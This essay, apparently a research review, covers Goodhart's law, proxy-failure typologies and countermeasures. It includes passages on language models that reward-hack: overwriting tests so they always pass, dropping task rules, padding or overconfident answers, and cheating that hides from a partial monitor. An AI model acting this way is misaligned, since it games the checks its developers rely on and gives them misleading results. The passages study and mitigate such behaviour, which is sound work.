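| Randomness | Pupils' limits were always split between four and six hours | All the limits were five hours, but this year's pupils are split | The policy changes which families apply, and the new pupils are split |

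The cells are less distinct than they look. Mateusz concedes that, strictly speaking, intervening on a causal diagram's variables cannot change the diagram. If an intervention seems to break the diagram, the diagram was incomplete. A complete diagram of the school would have included tiredness from the start, so that case is also a learning failure.

The same failure can fall in different rows depending on how someone draws the diagram, because, as Mateusz notes, intermediate variables can be folded into a single arrow. If tiredness is a variable in the diagram, the school has missed part of the structure. If the diagram has only an arrow from homework to learning, the school has the structure right but the function wrong. Mateusz suggests checking structure, function and randomness in that order to find which one failed, but this gives a single answer only after someone has chosen a diagram.

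### Where the four categories go

Mateusz also classifies each of Garrabrant's categories. Causal failure is an error of structure, since the optimizer thinks the intervention affects the goal when it doesn't. Extremal failure is a special case of an error of function. In adversarial failure, the environment has changed between learning and acting. This last placement is only partly right, because in Garrabrant's definition the regulator's use of the proxy gives the adversary a reason to act. Many adversarial failures therefore belong with those that the optimizer's own intervention sets off.

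The treatment of regressional failure is harder to accept. Mateusz says it occurs when the intervention affects the measure directly as well as through the goal, and that this direct effect, an extra arrow in the diagram, is what Garrabrant calls noise. Mateusz's reason for not treating the noise as one of the diagram's random terms is that other variables do not affect those terms.

But regressional failure doesn't require anything to affect the noise. Someone who picks a health programme for its high trial score has probably picked one whose trial was lucky, but their choice didn't cause the luck. The extra arrow better describes a teacher who changes pupils' grades, which is a causal failure.

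Regressional failure fits more naturally under randomness, as the mistake of underestimating the noise. Demski and Garrabrant remark that it seems the easiest form to beat: "just use Bayes!" Someone who applies Bayes' rule to a high trial score will allow for luck and, on average, correctly estimate the programme's quality. The score still overstates that quality, even though the person hasn't misunderstood anything.

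### Is every Goodhart failure a misunderstanding?

According to Mateusz, all Goodhart problems stem from misunderstanding the causal relationships between intervention, goal and measure. This conflicts with Manheim and Garrabrant's view that causal failure doesn't require a misunderstanding.

The two claims rest on different definitions. Mateusz counts a Goodhart failure only if the goal changes by less than the optimizer expected and the optimizer, once it learns this, sees that it should have intervened differently. An optimizer with no misunderstanding has already chosen what it would choose with full knowledge, so it cannot have a Goodhart failure under this definition. The claim about misunderstanding therefore nearly restates the definition.

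Suppose the company that hires by test score knows exactly how noisy its test is. It hires the top-scoring tenth, and the correlation between score and performance among those hired falls by as much as the company predicted. Manheim and Garrabrant's definition counts this as a Goodhart effect, but Mateusz's doesn't count it as a failure, because the company would do the same again. Mateusz's typology is therefore complete for a smaller set of cases than Manheim and Garrabrant's definition covers. It also assumes that the optimizer's preferences stay fixed, so it leaves out cases where someone comes to want the metric itself.

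The typology is also too broad. One of Mateusz's examples of an error of function is the belief, before Kepler, that planets moved in circles at constant speed. Another is biologists' earlier expectation that an animal's metabolic rate rises with the two-thirds power of its mass. Max Kleiber found that it rises with the three-quarters power. For an animal 10,000 times as heavy as another, the old rule predicts a metabolic rate about 460 times as high, and Kleiber's predicts 1,000 times. These are real errors about functions, but nobody was trying to change the planets' orbits or using one quantity as a target in place of another.

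Mateusz's example of Alzheimer's disease is much closer to a Goodhart failure. Researchers worked on drugs against the amyloid plaques found in patients' brains, but the plaques may be only a symptom, in which case removing them need not help. This example has a proxy, a goal and an intervention. The typology doesn't require a proxy, though, and Mateusz mostly leaves the measure out. None of the nine ways the homework policy could fail involves the exams. A scheme that covers every mistaken belief about cause and effect will include every Goodhart failure that comes from such a belief, but it won't separate those failures from other mistakes.

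### One mechanism and no list

John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) take the opposite approach in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*. They propose a single mechanism that all the failures share, which they call proxy failure. Their opening example is from Hanoi, where French colonial officials began paying for dead rats in 1902. When the corpses became a nuisance, the officials paid one cent for each tail instead. Soon rats without tails were running through the city, and some residents were breeding rats for the reward. When the programme ended, people released the now worthless rats and the rat population surged.

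John and colleagues argue that pressure towards proxy failure arises when a regulator rewards or selects agents according to a proxy and the system is complex enough to offer ways of raising the proxy that are partly independent of the goal. The agents, or the selection process, then tend to find whichever of these ways takes the least effort. If a city pays a bounty for each rat, and catching a rat takes an hour while raising one takes ten minutes, a resident can earn six times as much in the same time by breeding them.

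A signal can be gamed without anyone intending it. John and colleagues describe how, in the ancestors of primates and horses, a mother's body used a hormone as a sign that an embryo was viable. Embryos then evolved to produce a similar hormone, which improved their chances of survival. Mothers came to require more of the hormone, and embryos came to produce more of it.

The mechanism predicts only a pressure toward failure, because other forces can keep the proxy tracking the goal. For example, a company whose sales department inflates its figures may go bankrupt, which gives managers a reason to stop the practice. This makes the theory more realistic but harder to test, because researchers can attribute any failure to strong pressure and any lack of failure to an opposing force. John and colleagues say that nobody has rigorously tested their hypothesis that more complex systems make failure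 more likely, and that it is unclear what a formal model of the mechanism would look like.

They reduce Garrabrant's four categories to two. Regressional and extremal failures are problems of inference, in which the regulator reads too much into a proxy without changing anything. Causal and adversarial failures are problems of control, in which someone's action changes the proxy or the goal. In their account, extremal failure is arguably a general version of regressional failure, and adversarial failure is a special case of causal failure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* merges a different pair, regressional and causal, so there is no single obvious way to reduce the categories to a smaller set.

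To bring the inference problems under their mechanism, John and colleagues argue that a robot that acts on a faulty inference makes the measure worse. This is sometimes true, but not in general. A company that hires an applicant who scored well on its test by luck has acted on a faulty inference, but the test is exactly as accurate as before.

### Objections from the commentaries

In *Proxy failures in practice*, a commentary published with the article, Kapeller, Pühringer and colleagues (2024) argue that many proxies fail without any feedback that pushes them further from the goal. Scientific publishers, for instance, make profits of 20% to 40%, partly because researchers write and review papers without pay. Profit would therefore be a poor guide to how well these companies perform even if nobody responded to it. Similarly, universities may count a scientist's public appearances as a sign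 of useful influence, but influence can also be harmful, as it was when eugenicists had a huge audience in the 1920s.

Burns (2024), in *Proxies, heuristics, and goal alignment*, considers the mental shortcut of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. This proxy can mislead people, especially after heavy news coverage, but it doesn't get worse with use. Burns suggests that this is because a person's memory has no goals that conflict with their decisions, whereas the residents of Hanoi wanted a steady income more than they wanted fewer rats.

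Both commentaries show that a theory of proxy failure doesn't cover everything that can be wrong with a proxy, but they don't show that it misses any Goodhart effects. Manheim and Garrabrant's definition of those effects also excludes a proxy that was bad before anyone optimized it.

*On abstract goals' perverse effects on proxies* (Fernández-Dols, 2024) makes a more fundamental objection when it argues that the fault often lies with the goal. Goals such as justice or sanctity have no accurate measure, and institutions can survive for centuries on the illusion that they are achieving them. Churches have lasted for thousands of years although careful observance of their rites does not guarantee sanctity. If a goal has no definite value, the discrepancy between it and a proxy has no definite value either. That is a problem for the four categories and the causal diagrams as much as for John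 and colleagues. The objection is less convincing about Hanoi, where Fernández-Dols blames the impossible goal of building a new France in Asia, because the number of rats was a definite quantity and breeding them raised it.

### Conditions instead of categories

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth takes the term "proxy failure" from John and colleagues but asks more precisely under what conditions maximizing a proxy makes things worse. Neth starts from a 2020 model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, in which the proxy ignores some features that people value, and improving any feature uses limited resources. Maximizing the proxy then drives every ignored feature to its lowest possible level, because any resources spent on an ignored feature could have gone to one that the proxy counts.

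In Neth's example, whether maximizing the proxy does harm depends on the starting point. The value of a state is its happiness, x, plus its beauty, y. Neither can be negative, and limited resources keep 2^x + 2^y at or below 20. The proxy counts only happiness, and maximizing it leads to an x of 4.25 and a y of 0, for a total value of 4.25. That is a loss if x and y both start at 3, where the total is 6, but a small gain if both start at 2, where the total is 4.

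Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed a condition for harm, which says roughly that nobody can keep moving in one direction without running out of resources or losing value. Neth argues that the condition is too weak, because it holds in the example above even for the starting point from which the proxy does no harm. Neth also argues that it is too strong, because it excludes every case in which there is a limit to how bad things can get, and proxies can do harm in those cases too.

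A theorem of this kind covers every case that meets its assumptions, but only those cases. A proxy that includes all the right features but gives them the wrong weights falls outside the model.

### The price of completeness

A reader of Mateusz's post asked whether the typology could explain why new language models might improve on a benchmark published before their training but not on one published afterwards. The typology allows several explanations. The training data may have contained the older benchmark's questions, which is an error of structure if the developer overlooked that path to a high score. The older benchmark may reward a skill that stops adding to general ability beyond some level, which is an error of function. Or the developer may have tested many versions and released one that scored well by luck, which is an error of randomness. If the developer has misunderstood something,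 the typology guarantees that the mistake is one of these three kinds, but it doesn't indicate which, and the developer would have to run the same checks without it.

The single mechanism has a similar weakness. In another commentary, Moldoveanu (2024) describes a salesperson who earns 10% on the first $1 million of sales in a quarter, 15% on the second million and 20% on anything above that. Someone who sells $4 million in a year earns $400,000 if the sales are spread evenly across the quarters, but $650,000 if they all close in one quarter. Both of John and colleagues' conditions hold, so there is pressure towards failure. Both would still hold if the company paid a flat 10%, although the salesperson would then gain nothing by moving sales between quarters. From the conditions, the company can expect some kind of gaming, but it can't tell whether its commission scheme rewards moving sales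 between quarters.

A complete scheme can still be useful as a checklist. The school might not have thought about which families its homework policy would attract until it tried to fill in the last cell of the table. But the typology is complete because it defines every failure as a mistake and its categories are broad enough to hold any mistake about causes and effects. The term "extremal" comes from a list with a much weaker claim to completeness, yet it describes a failure more specifically. It means that the old relationship would have held if the proxy had stayed within its familiar range.

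## Does the category predict which countermeasure will work?

Garrabrant's 2017 post gave advice for each of the four categories. If the advice is right, someone who identifies a failure's category also knows how to respond. The list would then be useful even though its categories overlap and omit some failures.

### Garrabrant's advice

When regressional error is the only problem, Garrabrant recommends still choosing the option with the highest proxy value, because it also has the highest expected goal value. An accurate forecast requires discounting the score. For example, the company that hires by test score would expect a performance of 60 from an applicant who scored 70. If the company doesn't know how much to discount, it can choose people by one test and forecast their performance from a second test with independent errors. Machine-learning researchers similarly set aside part of their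 data for testing. A proxy that follows the goal more closely also helps.

For causal failures, the advice is to choose among existing cases instead of intervening to raise the proxy, because choosing a high scorer doesn't disturb whatever produced the score. Someone who has to intervene should first check that raising the proxy raises the goal. For example, the company could coach a random half of its current staff in test technique and see whether their work improves.

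The countermeasure for extremal failures is to avoid the very highest proxy values. Quantilization does this by picking at random from a high-scoring group, such as the top tenth of options. Regularization does it by penalizing options that are unlike ordinary ones. Both keep the choice closer to the range in which people observed the relationship between proxy and goal.

Garrabrant has much less to offer against adversaries. Keeping the proxy secret may stop employees from gaming it, but probably not a superintelligent AI. The other suggestion is to choose a very simple proxy and optimize it so hard that adversaries can't influence the result. For example, if someone searches for a way to reach Mars using a complicated goal, an adversary might slip in a plan that also builds a dangerous AI. If the search selects only for speed, that plan may lose to a faster one without the addition. Garrabrant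 stresses that this is not a good strategy, and notes that the fastest trip would probably involve acceleration that kills the passengers.

### Conflicting advice

In the Mars example, the defence against adversaries causes an extremal failure. Countermeasures can conflict in hiring too. Suppose 10,000 people apply for 20 jobs. As before, performance averages 50, and performance and test error both have a standard deviation of 10. The company can hire the 20 highest scorers, as the regressional advice recommends, or quantilize by drawing 20 names at random from the top 1,000. The table shows the average performance of the people it hires.

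| What is wrong with the test | Top 20 | Random 20 from the top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Only luck | 72 | 62 |
| People who score above 90 do little except take tests, and perform at 40 | 40 | 62 |
| 200 applicants of average ability buy the answers and outscore everyone else | 50 | 60 |

If the company knows which row it is in, it can use the category to choose a countermeasure. If it knows only that it is in one of the first two rows, the random draw is better when the chance of the second is above about 32%. More specific knowledge would help more than the category. A company that knew the trouble started at a score of 90 could hire the 20 people just below it, whose performance would average about 69.

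The random draw also makes cheating less rewarding. A single applicant who buys the answers is almost certain to get a job under the first rule but has only a 2% chance under the second. The drawback is that an honest applicant with an excellent score also has only a 2% chance under the second rule.

Suppose the company follows the other adversarial advice and hires the 20 fastest typists, because typing speed is simple and hard to fake in person. If its correlation with performance is 0.2, their performance will average about 56. That is better than hiring the top 20 when answers are for sale, but worse than the random draw in every row. Hiring the fastest typists also goes against the advice to find a closely related proxy and avoid extreme values.

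A company that follows the causal advice and refuses to coach anyone can raise the average score of its hires only by being more selective, which moves it closer to extreme scores. Applicants can also still coach themselves.

### Limiting drift and selection

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty, a form of regularization, did not measurably improve the true score at a given amount of drift from the original model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* shows how the penalty can fail when the reward is true usefulness plus a heavy-tailed error.

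For example, suppose the chance that an ordinary answer has an error above t is 1/t², which is a heavy tail. A model could add at least 10 to its average reward by giving answers with errors above 1,000 one time in 100, at a KL divergence of about 0.08. It could gain as much from errors above a million one time in 100,000, at a KL divergence of only about 0.00015. The penalty is then almost zero, and nearly all the model's answers are the same as before. If the chance were e^−t, a light tail, both strategies would have a KL divergence of about 10.

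The paper also proves that if the error is light-tailed and independent of usefulness, and usefulness has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty raises usefulness without limit. Similar results hold under slightly stricter conditions when a developer instead accepts answers above a reward threshold.

When the error is independent of usefulness, both the heavy-tailed and light-tailed cases are regressional, so the developer needs to know the type of tail as well as the category. Garrabrant's remedies for regressional failure also don't include the proposed fix, a bounded or light-tailed reward.

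These results show which models are possible, but training might not find the bad ones. The researchers also tested two reward models and found scores that mostly looked light-tailed. When they searched for answers with unusually high rewards, the best one was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would have added only about 0.02 to the average reward, at a KL divergence of 13. This is reassuring about those two models, but the positive result may not apply to them because real errors are probably not independent of usefulness.

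A developer can also limit selection directly. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studies best-of-n sampling and a softer version that picks one of the n answers at random, favoring higher scores. Its algorithm, HedgeTune, looks for the setting at which the true reward peaks. This requires the true reward for a sample of answers, or a good substitute such as the score from a more expensive model.

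One test used 60,000 answers to a single prompt and a proxy that matched the true reward except among the highest scores, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true reward. When this reversal affected the top 5% of answers, the tuned soft version got about 10% more true reward than best-of-n once n reached about 50. In a second test, with proxies trained on noisy preference labels, tuning again avoided the decline in true reward. When a proxy always conflicted with the true reward, the best setting was to ignore the proxy.

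Khalaf and colleagues attribute the decline to the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder in an auction tends to have overestimated the item's value. That explanation is regressional, but the failure they built in the first test is extremal. The mismatch did no harm because HedgeTune relies on measurements of the true reward and can be used without identifying the type of failure.

They also state a theorem that the true reward has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger. Their conditions allow any bounded, non-negative true reward, but the theorem fails for some of these. Suppose the true reward is 0 for the bottom half of proxy scores, 1 from there to the 99th percentile, 0 from there to the 99.99th, and 1 above that. The average true reward under best-of-n is then 0.93 when n is 6, 0.06 when n is 500 and 0.99 when n is 50,000. For best-of-n, the theorem does hold if the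 true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises, and a developer who stops strengthening selection at the first peak is relying on that assumption.

### Four experiments from 2026

Several recent mitigation studies allow a more direct test because they deal with failures in the same category. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a language model had to combine given numbers to reach a target. It returned a solution with a test, and earned the reward if the solution passed. It could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, removing the rule that each number may be used only once, or changing the numbers. All three are causal failures, but a monitor detected only the first.

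When the researchers penalized the cheating that the monitor detected, the model stopped replacing the test but removed the rule in about 26% of its attempts. They then tried gradient routing. This method adds two sets of new parameters to the model and lets flagged attempts change only one set, which the developers delete after training. Cheating of all kinds fell almost to zero, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more problems than before training.

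Two remedies for the same causal failure had very different results because they used an unreliable monitor in different ways. Ward and colleagues chose settings where penalties lead to hidden cheating, so the 26% figure doesn't measure how often that happens in practice.

Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, gave a model coding tasks with deliberately wrong tests, so that it could pass only by cheating. It cheated on 27% of them. Adding a written specification against reward hacking to the prompt cut this to 2%. The most effective ways of adjusting the model's internal activations cut it to 0–3%, and one of them also raised the share of ordinary tasks the model solved from 75% to 82%. This is another causal failure, but Garrabrant's advice doesn't include telling the optimizer what you want. That remedy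 requires an optimizer that can understand and follow instructions. Meek and colleagues tested only one model, and they expect prompt instructions to become less effective during long tasks.

A remedy can also replace one causal failure with another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a penalty on long answers, because reward models often score answers higher just for being longer. The average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens (pieces of words), but accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41, and the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Training without the penalty had left accuracy and confidence about where they started, so the penalty caused the change. This is probably because expressing doubt takes extra words and reward models tend to score confident answers higher. Classifying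 the original bias as causal would not have helped the developers predict this, but a list of features that reward models score highly might have.

More specific labels did help Liu and colleagues decide where to apply a remedy, although they used the same remedy whatever the label. Their method, HARVE, edits the final scoring step of a reward model. For each model, they found the three or four of their 13 labeled patterns on which it did worst and removed the features behind those mistakes. Across eight reward models, the rate of preferring good answers on the targeted patterns rose by an average of 21.1 percentage points, 13.7 more than with the better of two retraining methods. For the model that had usually preferred answers without the necessary caveats, the rate across its targeted patterns rose from 46% to 83%, and the rate on other patterns hardly changed.

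None of the four studies used Garrabrant's categories to choose a remedy or predict its effect. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) names all four categories, but as background to its study of one mitigation method, in which a separate judge approves an agent's actions. The categories could still be useful for choosing remedies, since the researchers may never have tried them for that.

### Remedies for metrics that people game

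Manheim's *Building less-flawed metrics* advises people who design metrics for schools, companies and governments. Most of its methods address gaming, so they go well beyond Garrabrant's brief suggestions about adversaries.

- **Secret metrics:** People can't game a measure they don't know about, but they can still pursue the goal if they understand it. Secrecy weakens with repeated use, because people see who gets rewarded and work out why. It therefore suits measures that change each time, such as exams with new questions.
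- **Randomization:** The designer announces the possible measures and lets chance decide how much each one counts. If an applicant can add 20 points by cheating on one of two tests, and a coin toss decides which test counts, the expected gain is only 10.
- **After-the-fact choice:** The designer sets some weights, or discards measures that people have gamed, once the results are in. This delays feedback and gives dishonest managers an opportunity to favour their friends.
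- **Multiple metrics:** Extra measures reduce the pressure to neglect whatever the first one left out. They help less if people can cheat on all of them in the same way.

Some of these remedies work across categories. Averaging two tests defends against gaming, but it also reduces regressional error. If the tests have independent errors, the company's top tenth of applicants will have an average performance of about 64 instead of 62. Other remedies involve trade-offs. Random weights make cheating less rewarding, but they may give too much weight to a poor measure, and many people will find them unfair.

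Manheim also suggests using a metric as a minimum standard instead of something to maximize, which resembles Garrabrant's advice on extremal failure. But Manheim's example of airline crews shows how a limit can backfire. Once regulators capped the hours crews could work, airlines began scheduling them as close to the cap as possible, and some crews may have ended up working longer than before.

The paper reports no field trials of these methods. The closest evidence it cites is research by Imran Rasul and colleagues, including a study of the Nigerian civil service. It summarizes this research as showing that autonomy works better for civil servants than extensive measurement. That supports measuring less, but doesn't show whether secret or random metrics work. English emergency departments brought in extra staff while the government was measuring waits, which suggests that unannounced measurement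 could help, although it wasn't tested there.

### Grouping remedies by what they change

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* groups remedies by the three forces in its Proxy Compression Hypothesis. Developers can reduce compression by scoring different qualities separately, rewarding individual steps of an answer, or grading against a detailed checklist. They can control amplification by limiting how far the model drifts, capping rewards, or stopping training early. They can address co-adaptation by updating the evaluator as the model changes, sometimes by training the two against each other.

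The survey's remedies roughly match Garrabrant's advice. Reducing compression resembles finding a closer proxy, and controlling amplification resembles avoiding extreme values. Updating the evaluator has no counterpart in the 2017 post, although it suits adversarial failures, where a proxy that used to work may have become a target for gaming. Garrabrant's advice for causal failures, to select instead of intervening, has no close equivalent in the survey, probably because most of the survey's remedies are for developers who have already decided to train a model.

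The survey's grouping is useful because it shows developers which part of the system each remedy changes before they have diagnosed the failure, but it doesn't show which group to try first. The survey argues that developers need both weaker optimization and a reshaped reward, because weaker optimization can't repair an unreliable reward and excessive optimization can still defeat a reshaped one. Updating the evaluator also has to include outside evidence, such as fresh human preferences, or the model and evaluator may settle on the same mistakes. This advice is sensible, but following it means using remedies from every group.

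### An experiment that could settle the question

Researchers could settle the question by testing every remedy on failures they had built themselves, so that they knew the category of each. The table below lists five such failures and the remedy that best fits Garrabrant's advice for each.

| Failure | How to build it | Favoured remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional, light tails | Add bell-curve errors to the true score | Take the highest score |
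| Regressional, heavy tails | Add power-law errors to the true score | Take the highest score |
| Extremal | Reverse the proxy among the top 5% of answers | Choose at random among high scorers |
| Causal | Train a model on a proxy that gives points for padding | Select among existing answers |
| Adversarial | Let a second model with its own goal learn how the proxy works | Keep the proxy secret |

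If the categories predict what works, each favoured remedy should do best on the failure it is meant for. Comparing the two regressional rows tests whether differences within a category matter more than differences between categories. *Catastrophic Goodhart* gives good reason to expect different results in those rows. The study should also include mixed failures, since real cases often have more than one component.

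Researchers would have to test a remedy on what the system produces after being optimized with that remedy in place. Lamparth and colleagues prove that researchers can't use scores on a fixed set of earlier answers to tell a successful remedy from one that moves the bias elsewhere or makes the true reward worse, even if they know the true reward of every answer in the set. They recommend testing with at least two different starting models and tracking features that the remedy did not target, including length, confidence and sycophancy. Of the 30 published mitigation works they surveyed, none reported enough evidence to establish that a remedy had removed one bias without creating another. Twelve found that the true reward had risen but did not report the necessary evidence about side effects.

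Even a clear pattern in the results would not show that knowing the category helps engineers, because they may be able to choose the right remedy without it. To test this, researchers could give engineers the same failures to fix, tell a random half of the engineers each failure's category, and compare the two groups' true scores.
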